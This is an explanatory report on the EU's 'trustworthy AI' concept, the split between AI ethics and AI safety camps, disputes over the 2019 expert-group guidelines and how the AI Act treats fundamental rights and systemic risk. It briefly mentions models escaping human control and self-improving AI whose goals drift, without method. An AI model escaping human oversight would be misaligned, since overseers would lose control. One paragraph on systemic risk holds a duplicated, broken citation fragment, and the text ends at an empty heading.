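# European "trustworthy AI": fundamental rights, systemic risk and the ethics–safety split

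## Trustworthy AI, fundamental rights, systemic risk and the two camps

"Trustworthy AI" is the European Union's term for artificial intelligence that is lawful, ethical and robust. The definition comes from guidelines that a group of 52 experts wrote in 2019 for the European Commission, the EU's executive. The phrase has since passed into legislation through the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and regulates AI across the Union. The Act aims to foster trustworthy AI in Europe, according to the Commission's *AI Act* page.

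The Act addresses two different concerns. One is harm to people's fundamental rights, such as when software that sorts job applications marks women down. The law deals with this mainly by placing heavier obligations on "high-risk systems", which are AI systems put to certain uses, for example in hiring or policing. The other is large-scale danger from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the Act calls "systemic risk". These models can perform many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. In its Q&A on the Act, the European Commission gives as examples of systemic risk chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large cyberattacks, models that escape human control, and the strategic distortion of what people do or believe.

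Concerns about fundamental rights and about systemic risk have different advocates, who often quarrel. It is disputed whether putting both concerns under the phrase "trustworthy AI" and into the AI Act reduced the quarrel in Brussels or only moved it out of public view.

### The two camps

People in the "ethics camp" put first the harms that existing systems already cause, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, while those in the "safety camp" put first the risk of catastrophe, including the possibility that humans lose control of very capable systems. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. Häggström is a mathematician who says his sympathies lie mainly with safety.

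The dispute drew wide public attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that some of the most heartfelt criticism came from researchers who were also working to reduce AI's harms. These researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored the harm the industry was already causing.

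The two camps usually argue over attention and money. The ethics camp complains that talent, funding and concern directed at unlikely disasters do not go to people whom algorithms are harming now. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the "distraction argument". The safety camp's complaint, which they call the "scoping argument", is that a demand for justice or inclusivity is hard to turn into a requirement that an engineer can build into a model. In law, the dispute is about what to address first. Legislators and inspectors have limited time, and they can start with a welfare office's fraud-detection software or with a large laboratory's next model.

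It is unclear how much attention and funding or other resources each camp takes from the other. If total attention is fixed, any gain for safety is a loss for ethics, but interest in one could also increase attention to both. Häggström cites two preliminary studies from 2023 that suggest the latter. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after that spring's open letters. In the other, an experiment, people who were first introduced to safety concerns were more supportive of work on ethics problems. Häggström treats neither as conclusive. A regulator's staff is closer to fixed in size than newspaper coverage is, so the argument that safety distracts from ethics may apply more to enforcement than to public debate.

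Researchers in the two camps mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. However, about half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had published work that used the vocabulary of both. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score how far each of some 3,500 papers dealt with the other field. Only 32 papers attacked the other field. More than 95% fell into a category that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call disengagement and describe as deliberate refusal. That description seems too strong, since a paper on biased credit scores may have no reason to mention rogue models. Both studies cover research papers from around the world, and campaigners and officials in Brussels may behave differently.

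The labels fit some Brussels organisations only loosely. The Future of Life Institute opened an office there in mid-2021, according to the news site NEWS.am, and its director of European policy, Mark Brakel, described current harms as "AI safety failures today" that might worsen as systems grew more powerful. On the other side, AlgorithmWatch is an advocacy group that works on current harms. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), it says that it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence, AI with the full breadth of human ability, as the sole focus.

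### Fundamental rights in EU law

Fundamental rights are the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including privacy, data protection, free expression and non-discrimination. The Charter binds the EU's institutions in everything they do, as the European Commission's *When does the Charter apply?* explains, but it binds national authorities only when they are implementing EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review EU acts against the Charter, and the Commission can take a member state to that court for a breach. The Charter mostly does not bind private companies directly, so fundamental rights reach them through ordinary legislation. The AI Act matters to rights organisations because it can turn a right that people hold against public authorities into a duty on the firm that sells or uses the software. A violation does not have to affect many people. An employer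 that rejects even one applicant because of her ethnicity has discriminated.

### Systemic risk before the AI Act

Systemic risk, by contrast, is about scale from the start. The term comes from finance, where it refers to the breakdown of a whole system rather than one part. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up a board to watch for such breakdowns, now defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the real economy and the EU's internal market. The failure of one small bank does not meet this definition unless it causes other banks, and then the businesses that borrow from them, to fail too.

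The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gave the phrase "systemic risk" a much wider use. Article 34 requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from their services. It counts any actual or foreseeable negative effect on the exercise of fundamental rights as one such risk. Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act does not define "systemic risk" itself. In *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, Griffin sees the resulting assessments as an arena of political contest, because there is more than one way to turn broad principles into procedures.

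When the AI Act took up the phrase, it did supply a definition, and tied it to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Carey notes that the risks in question are wider than in finance, because they also come from the way a model interacts with the society around it. Among the effects that count are those on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Readers have taken this in different directions. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026)

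A comparison of international AI governance instruments describes the models concerned as posing "systemic risks to fundamental rights", whereas the Commission's examples of systemic risk are weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control and manipulation. A rights lawyer who knows the Digital Services Act and a safety researcher who thinks in terms of collapse can both find their meaning in the term "systemic risk".

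### Who makes EU law

Three institutions make most EU laws. The Commission proposes a law, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can each amend it. The law passes only if both adopt the same text. The Council often agrees on its position early, in a "general approach". The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* explains that this gives Parliament an idea of what the governments are likely to want.

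The two sides then usually bargain in trilogues, informal meetings of negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The EU's treaties do not mention them. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, describes how Parliament's rules came to require its negotiators to keep committees and the full chamber informed, while the number of meetings and the way negotiators conduct them remain uncodified. Parliament and the Council must still formally approve any deal. The public record is most detailed on opening positions and final texts and least detailed on the stage at which negotiators trade one demand for another, which makes any quarrel between the camps harder to trace.

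Choices about priorities continue after a law passes. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the Act.

### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) is the main guide to the stages of the Act. It dates the adoption of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, to 29 May 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives 16 June for Parliament and 29 June for the Council.

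- **June 2018:** The Commission appoints the expert group.
- **December 2018:** The expert group releases draft guidelines, and the Commission publishes a coordinated plan on AI.
- **April 2019:** The final guidelines define trustworthy AI.
- **February 2020:** The Commission sets out options for regulation in a white paper.
- **April 2021:** The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **October 2022:** Parliament and the Council sign the Digital Services Act.
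- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **December 2022:** The Council adopts its general approach to the AI Act.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter.
- **June 2023:** Parliament adopts its negotiating position.
- **December 2023:** Trilogue negotiators reach a political agreement.
- **August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **February 2025:** The first eight bans on AI practices take effect.
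- **July 2025:** The Commission publishes the Code of Practice.
- **August 2025:** Duties on providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **November 2025:** The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI.
- **July 2026:** The Omnibus becomes law and postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.
- **August 2026:** Most remaining rules apply, and enforcement against providers of general-purpose models begins.
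- **December 2026:** A ninth ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, takes effect.

### Three rival answers

One answer is that integration narrowed the split. If so, rights groups and safety groups should make many of the same demands, sign the same letters, attend the same events and rarely argue over whose risks matter more. AlgorithmWatch's willingness to consider long-term risks is slight evidence for this. Joint letters are weaker evidence than they look, because a letter can list everybody's demands without making anyone choose. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish "compartmentalized coexistence", in which the camps share a venue, divide up the work and talk past each other, from "critical bridging", in which they spell out their disagreements and still build something together, such as a common way of evaluating models. Only bridging is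 good evidence that the split has narrowed, since a hidden split would also look like coexistence from outside.

If integration hid the split, the quarrel should return, with the same people on the same sides, whenever a text has to rank risks, whether in a list of risks that companies must assess or in an office's enforcement priorities. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, describes such a contest over the AI Office. Bertuzzi writes that many officials in its safety unit have links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has put much of its effort into catastrophic risks, and that their agenda competes with an ethics tradition based on human rights. This is one journalist's commentary, and a link to a movement does not show how an official decides a case. Any regulator argues about priorities, so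 such disputes are evidence of a lasting split only if the same people stay on the same sides from one text to the next.

Another possibility is that the main conflict was always between industry and its critics, and that the split between ethics and safety mattered much less. If so, both camps should usually ask for stricter rules while companies and friendly governments ask for looser ones, and the big changes in the text should reflect that division. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes such pressure in 2023, when the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft met European policymakers and the start-ups Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha pressed the French and German governments. The European AI & Society Fund's *Standing up for safeguards* (2026) similarly describes civil society resisting a rollback of protections in the Omnibus. Both accounts come from industry's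 critics, who could be expected to put industry at the centre. Heavy lobbying in 2023 is also little evidence of what divided the expert group in 2018, so it does not establish that the main conflict was always with industry.

The same evidence can support more than one of these answers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension in the talks on the Code of Practice over whether systemic risk should centre on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as those to fundamental rights, and describes the result as a compromise. The compromise suggests that the split has been blunted, but the tension suggests that it has been hidden. The Omnibus is also ambiguous. It delayed the high-risk rules, which carry much of the Act's protection of rights, after the duties on general-purpose models had already begun to apply. The delay could be a victory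 for industry, or the order in which the rules apply could amount to a ranking of the risks. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports a more mundane explanation, which is that the technical standards were late.

If the ethics and safety camps don't argue publicly in Brussels about whose concerns should rank higher, it is hard to tell why. They may have settled the dispute, or they may be arguing in trilogues and drafting groups. Successive drafts of a text are more helpful than the final version because they show what was removed, and participants' accounts can sometimes show who wanted it removed.

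## Drafts of the 2019 ethics guidelines and what their authors said about them

The guidelines that defined trustworthy AI have two public versions, a draft of 18 December 2018 and the final text of 8 April 2019. Several people who worked on them have described what happened in between.

The Commission had asked its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write two documents: ethics guidelines for organisations that build or use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for governments and the EU institutions. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives the most detailed account of the work. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group at the Commission but wrote the paper in her own name. The members included academics from philosophy, law and computer science, as well as representatives of companies, consumer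 organisations, other NGOs and trade unions. They had six months to produce a first draft and three more to revise it. Smuha reports heavy criticism of this timetable, some of it from members.

Under its rules, the group adopted documents by consensus and voted only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead, but nobody did. The consensus covered the document as a whole, though, and its first page has a warning that not every member necessarily agrees with every statement, so a signature is weak evidence of what a member thought about any particular sentence.

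### From two components to three

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) divided trustworthy AI into two components. One was "ethical purpose", which combined fundamental rights, existing law and ethical principles. The other was technical robustness, because people with good intentions can still do harm if they haven't mastered the technology.

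A six-week consultation drew more than 500 comments. In many of them, according to Smuha, respondents objected that the draft mixed up ethics and law. A company that finds privacy listed in a voluntary ethics code, for example, might conclude that protecting privacy is voluntary. The group asked a small "legal task force" to remove the confusion, and it split the first component of trustworthy AI in two, so that the components became lawful, ethical and robust. The group also stressed more than it had in the draft that the guidelines were not a substitute for regulation or an argument against it.

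The level below the components consists of ethical principles. The draft had five, which the group took from the AI4People project. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, a member of the group, was first author of that project's main paper. The principles were beneficence ("do good"), non-maleficence ("do no harm"), autonomy, justice and explicability, which means roughly that people can understand how a system works and hold someone accountable for it. The final text has four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It drops beneficence, which Smuha lists among the most controversial points the group discussed.

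From the principles the group derived more concrete requirements. There were ten in the draft and seven in the final text, mostly because the group merged neighbours. Going by their names and contents, they correspond roughly like this:

| Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
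| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Non-discrimination; design for all | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| No separate requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The new requirement on well-being takes in some of what the draft had put under "do good", such as sustainability.

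The last part is a voluntary self-assessment list, which turns each requirement into questions an organisation can ask about its own system. The group had wanted to test the list on a few real uses before releasing it, but ran out of time, so it published the list in April and proposed a pilot. Organisations tested it from June to December 2019 and gave feedback through a survey and interviews. The group presented the final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page.

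### Where rights and technical safety sit

Fundamental rights appear throughout the framework. The group derived its principles and requirements from the EU's Charter and international human rights law. Privacy and non-discrimination are also requirements in their own right, and the requirement on human agency and oversight covers fundamental rights in general. After the split into three components, the same right could fall under both "lawful", as a right that a court can enforce, and "ethical", as a moral claim. Smuha describes the decision to build on fundamental rights as an important step towards common ground in a group that had very little of it.

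Technical safety has a smaller place, as the third component and one of the seven requirements. That requirement covers resilience to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility, all of which an engineer who works on brakes or medical scanners would recognise. These topics concern systems that fail at their task or that an attacker causes to fail. None concerns a system that becomes more dangerous because it is better at its task, which is what worries the safety camp. The December draft's requirements come closest to that worry in a sentence under human oversight, where the group wrote that systems must keep behaving as intended when feedback becomes sparser.

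"Safety" in the guidelines mostly means reliability, rather than what it means in the ethics–safety dispute, so the pairing of "ethical" and "robust" is not a compromise between the two camps. There is little sign that anyone in the group objected to requiring reliability. In the draft, the group listed its ten requirements alphabetically to stress that all were equally important. That was easy in a voluntary document that left each organisation to apply the list to its own case, but the group found it much harder to agree on which dangers to name.

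### The dispute over long-term risks

The draft's chapter on rights ended with five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, the scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". The group began this part by admitting that its members had not agreed on how serious the concerns were. It repeated the warning only for the long-term section, which it called "highly controversial", and asked the public for views.

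In that section, the group argued briefly that all existing AI was good only at particular tasks and needed experts to specify its goals. But some later developments, though possibly very unlikely, could do very great harm, so it made sense to keep them in mind and spend money on reducing the uncertainty. The group gave three examples and explained them in footnotes.

- **Artificial consciousness**, meaning systems that have subjective experience. The worry here was largely for the machines, which might suffer in large numbers or turn out to have a claim to rights.
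- **Artificial moral agents**, which reach moral judgments by themselves and act on them. These could make it hard to keep responsibility in human hands.
- **Self-improving artificial general intelligence**, which builds successive and possibly more powerful versions of itself. Its goals might drift away from human values even if the designers had put those values in carefully.

Only the last of these is a central concern of the safety camp. Machine suffering is neither a standard safety topic nor a harm to the people whose rights the Charter protects. A member could easily have rejected the section because of its first example while taking the last seriously.

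The argument also has a weakness, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm gives a reason to act only if the probability is above zero and can be roughly estimated. According to another footnote, science cannot compute the probability of "black swans", events so rare that nobody may have observed one. Members who thought general intelligence was a confused idea, or impossible, had no reason to accept the multiplication. The group seems to have failed to agree on this point. Smuha writes that members widely accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks but disagreed about whether general intelligence and moral agents were such risks.

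The final text reduces the section to a short paragraph and moves the examples to footnote 76, which attributes them to some members and adds that many others consider them unrealistic. The final version also omits the explanations of why each example might be dangerous and the notice that the group had failed to agree.

The group cut the long-term section down and removed its arguments, but the footnote still shows that members disagreed, and roughly in which direction. Some accounts overstate the change. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines*, which AlgorithmWatch published in English, that the section had "disappeared completely", though they quoted the footnote a few lines later. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had argued for the section as a member of the group, wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks".

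The consultation did not help settle the question. Smuha calls general intelligence and moral agents the most blatant case of contradictory comments, and thinks the public split much as the group had. At least one research group from the safety side took part. Avin and Belfield sent advice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. On the other side, the Center for Data Innovation (2019), a technology think tank, complained about the draft's negative tone and warned the group not to encourage "alarmists". The group's members were still debating the question in the last hour of their last meeting, in March 2019.

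Klöver and Fanta reported that this debate ended with two members, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and Floridi, threatening to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. They named no source for this and quoted neither Dignum nor Floridi. Smuha's account supports the claim that the argument was long and bitter, but she mentions no threat and names nobody.

If the report is accurate, this is the closest the guidelines' history comes to a real clash between ethics and safety, and industry was not obviously involved. The people on both sides were academics who worked on ethics. Smuha says more broadly that disagreements over general intelligence and beneficence often had nothing to do with whether members came from companies, universities or campaign groups. That counts against the idea that the only conflict that mattered was between industry and its critics, at least on this question in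 2019.

The disagreement also became harder to see. In December the group told the public in the body of the text that it could not agree, and asked for help. By April it had moved the disagreement to a footnote in a document that all 52 members had signed.

### The dispute over red lines

The argument over "red lines" was about present-day uses of AI and had quite different sides. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were asked to list things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger said industry members then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text.

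Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, gave a matching account. She said that industry members had been keen to play down the risks, and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, as the person who made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

Comparing the two public versions is less useful here than it was for long-term risks. The four red lines match the other four "critical concerns" in the December draft almost exactly, so at least some of the softening had probably happened before that draft was published. The December draft already mixed firm and softer wording. On weapons, the group described an uncontrollable arms race, then noted that autonomous weapons might reduce collateral damage. On scoring, it wrote that governments should never systematically score citizens,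 but elsewhere that people should ideally be able to opt out of scoring schemes. In the final version, the group moved the critical concerns again, from the chapter on rights to a closing section alongside examples of beneficial AI.

Metzinger concluded that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. That is too strong, given passages that Smuha quotes from the final text. The group wrote that some fundamental rights, and the principles tied to them, are absolute and that nobody may weigh them against other goals, and it gave human dignity as the example. It also wrote that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the AI system "should not proceed in that form".

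The final text has no list of forbidden *uses*. Suppose a city wants software that scores its residents on how well they behave. A red line against citizen scoring would rule this out before anyone wrote any code. Under the final guidelines, the city and its supplier, who both want the system, have to decide for themselves whether it violates dignity or involves an unacceptable trade-off, and to stop if it does. So I think Metzinger overstated what the group had deleted, but his complaint about the practical result was fair.

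Pachl also thought that industry had too many seats. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 experts from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM among the 52 members, and 26, or half, when they included lobby associations. Ten members came from consumer and civil rights organisations, and only four were experts in ethics. Pachl pointed out that the software company SAP had, in effect, three voices: its own expert, DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection.

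Smuha answers that companies had to be there because they would apply the guidelines, and that under the consensus rule no set of members could impose its views on the rest. The second point is true but doesn't really address the complaint. Consensus makes it hard to force a sentence into a text and much easier to get one removed, and Metzinger and Pachl were complaining about removals. The same rule would explain how two academics could have had so much influence over the long-term section, if they did threaten to leave. The count of 26 is also less significant than it looks, since a much smaller number of determined companies might have been enough to get text removed.

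### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger more broadly accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant taking part in long debates about ethics to delay or prevent binding law. He thought governments sometimes did the same. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague, and the idea of trustworthy machines "conceptual nonsense". But he also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, and he had signed them.

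Floridi replied within weeks in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, which cites Metzinger's op-ed among the criticisms. He answered the charge that voluntary guidelines are weak by arguing that law sets a minimum and ethics covers what an organisation should do beyond it, such as refusing to leave a medical decision entirely to an algorithm even where the law would allow it. He added that ethics can also help to shape later laws. He responded to the objection that the guidelines were unoriginal by saying that more than 70 sets of AI principles already existed, and that companies could choose whichever one justified what they already did. He argued that a single authoritative European standard would make that harder.

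This is a reasonable defence of having guidelines, but Floridi doesn't address Metzinger's more specific complaints about the red lines and the reported threat to withdraw. He writes that regulation may in some cases be premature or stifle innovation, the kind of argument Metzinger suspected companies of hiding behind. Floridi discloses that Google, which had a seat in the group, had funded some of his research, but this isn't evidence of why he held his views on long-term risk.

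Smuha answered the charge more directly. She thought it was wrong to blame the group for the lack of binding rules, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and expert groups have no power to make law. Plenty of EU law already applied to AI. In its June 2019 policy recommendations, the same group called for the EU to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns" and to consider mandatory traceability, auditing and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives.

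The recommendations are the best evidence against the charge that the ethics debate was meant to prevent regulation. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting them, and Pachl had expected this to be difficult because DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws. Nevertheless, a group in which industry held half the seats asked the EU to consider legislation. Less than two years later, the Commission proposed the AI Act, which includes a ban on social scoring, one of the original red lines.

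It may still have caused some delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time. This delayed the discussion by months rather than years, and the tight timetable explains the delay at least as well as a corporate plan does. Smuha notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days. The white paper published in that period, in February 2020, only set out options.

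The white paper disappointed Metzinger again, and this time another member of the group, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, joined him in criticising it publicly. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, for Tagesspiegel Background, they wrote that the Commission had published the paper without waiting for the group's final results, and that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They liked the plan to check AI systems before sale, but objected that it would apply only in high-risk sectors and that the paper did not address autonomous weapons. Their criticism was now directed mainly at the Commission. The article does not mention artificial general intelligence, which the group had argued about until its last hour a year earlier.

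### How far to trust the participants

Metzinger, the main source on both disputes, doesn't fit either camp. He wanted bans on citizen scoring and facial recognition, both typical demands of the ethics camp, but he also wanted the guidelines to address general intelligence and conscious machines. Häggström, from the safety side, took much the same view. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) recounts working with Metzinger on passages that did not make it into the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and endorsed the accusation that industry uses ethical debates to buy time, so concern about long-term risk did not distract either man from holding companies to account.

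Häggström's account adds little independent evidence about what went on in the group, because he had worked with Metzinger and was largely quoting Metzinger's op-ed. Klöver and Fanta also relied heavily on Metzinger, though they spoke to other members too. The three sources on the cutting of the long-term section may therefore be closer to one. The evidence on the red lines is stronger, because Pachl confirmed that industry had pushed to remove the term. However, when the article appeared she was about to negotiate the policy recommendations with Bonefeld-Dahl, and public pressure on DigitalEurope would have been useful to her.

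People who lose a committee argument have more reason to talk about it than people who win. They also know exactly which of their sentences were cut, and may blame lobbying for cuts partly caused by length, deadlines or colleagues who honestly disagreed. Smuha has the opposite bias, since she had helped to run the process and was defending it. That makes her admission that members fought over general intelligence until the end more credible, because it hardly flatters the group.

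The members who got what they wanted have said much less about the negotiations. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, and Floridi defended the result without describing how it was reached. The group's internal drafts from before December 2018 could show when the red lines became "critical concerns", but probably not who asked for the change or why.

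## How the AI Act regulates fundamental rights and systemic risk

The AI Act deals with fundamental rights and systemic risk mostly in different chapters. Its rules on rights apply to AI systems and depend on what people use a system for, while its rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models and depend on how capable a model is. The Digital Omnibus, the Act's first formal set of amendments, changed parts of both when it took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the whole amended Act with the changes marked.

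The text of a law is good evidence of which concerns legislators combined in it, but it doesn't show how authorities apply the rules or who asked for a particular article.

### What became of the 2019 guidelines

Article 1 lists the Act's purposes, which are to improve the internal market, promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, protect health, safety and fundamental rights against the harmful effects of AI *systems*, and support innovation. The Act doesn't define "trustworthy", although Article 3 defines about 70 other terms. Article 1 mentions general-purpose models only in its list of what the Act contains, and it doesn't mention systemic risk.

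The AI Act refers to the expert group's 2019 guidelines in its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals impose no duties. Recital 27 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original text of the Act, describes the guidelines' seven requirements as non-binding principles and as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Article 95 also lists the guidelines among the things that such codes may draw on.

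Much of the guidelines' substance became binding through Articles 9 to 15, which require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, govern their data, document the system, make it transparent, allow for human oversight and ensure that it is accurate and robust. These requirements are close to the 2019 list. But the Act mostly leaves sustainability, which the expert group had placed under societal and environmental well-being, to voluntary codes, apart from a duty to document how much energy a general-purpose model consumes.

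Legislators added the chapter on systemic risk only during the negotiations after 2021. It did not come from the guidelines, whose seven requirements did not address dangers that grow with a model's capabilities. The term "trustworthy AI" in Article 1 therefore covers both this chapter and the rules that largely came from the guidelines.

### Banned uses

Article 5 bans using AI to manipulate people, or to exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans social scoring, predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality, and building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. Police may not use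 real-time facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions.

Most of these bans have conditions. Social scoring is illegal only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. A city would probably break the ban if it refused library cards to people with parking offences, but a library could probably use an automated points system to suspend people who kept returning books late. Police may use real-time facial recognition to look for missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and stop if the request is rejected.

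The AI Act addresses three of the four red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann drew up in 2018. It places qualified bans on social scoring and facial recognition. For AI that operates in disguise it requires disclosure, and Article 50 obliges providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because Article 2 excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

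The Omnibus added a ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider of a general image generator also breaks the law if the system foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. In the recitals, the European Union justifies the ban by citing rights including dignity, privacy and non-discrimination, and weighs it against free expression and the freedom to run a business. The safeguards it suggests include training a model to refuse requests, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Companies use the same methods to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. Here, at least, protecting a right and making a model safe require the same engineering, though this doesn't settle which of the two an authority should check first.

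### High-risk uses

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product that EU law requires an outside body to check, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. The second, which matters more for fundamental rights, is to have a use listed in Annex III. The annex lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and democracy. Under essential services, for example, it covers software that decides who is eligible for public benefits, scores people's creditworthiness or prices life and health insurance.

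A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk despite being on the list, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this decision and register the system, and an authority can overrule it. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate them.

The central duty for providers of high-risk systems is risk management under Article 9. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, take measures against them, and revisit the analysis as they learn how the system behaves in use. A company that sells software for ranking job applications might notice that career breaks lower an applicant's score, which puts many women at a disadvantage. It would have to measure the effect against criteria set in advance, then change the data or the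 model. Article 10 also requires it to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it doesn't cover a manager who uses a fair ranking unfairly. The provider also doesn't have to eliminate every risk, but the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges. In most cases it will be the provider, at least until an authority looks into it.

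### Who must assess the effect on rights

Article 27 makes deployers responsible for the fundamental rights impact assessment, because the effect on people depends on how an organisation uses a system. The duty covers only public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance, so most private companies are exempt. Systems for critical infrastructure are also exempt.

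Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The deployer then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on the market comply with EU law. Deployers that are public authorities must also put a summary in an EU database. Article 27 doesn't require a deployer to consult the people concerned, or to abandon the system if the risks look serious. The Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching deployers' general duties under Article 26, but not for skipping this assessment. Member states have to set the penalties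 for other infringements themselves, so the penalty for skipping an assessment may vary by country.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the assessment required by Article 27 is only a minimum, so national authorities may examine a system more rigorously before using it. Providers' duties, by contrast, are the same throughout the EU, mainly so that companies can sell their systems across borders. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the Act identifies and argue that AI could also affect others.

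The Omnibus made the assessment easier to complete. In the earlier wording, which the European Commission's *Article 27* page preserves, the assessment had to "complement" any data protection assessment the deployer had already made. Now the deployer may refer to that document or copy parts of it. All six elements remain, so the change could just save paperwork. But busy deployers could also reuse a privacy analysis where they should have considered discrimination.

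### Authorities and remedies for people affected

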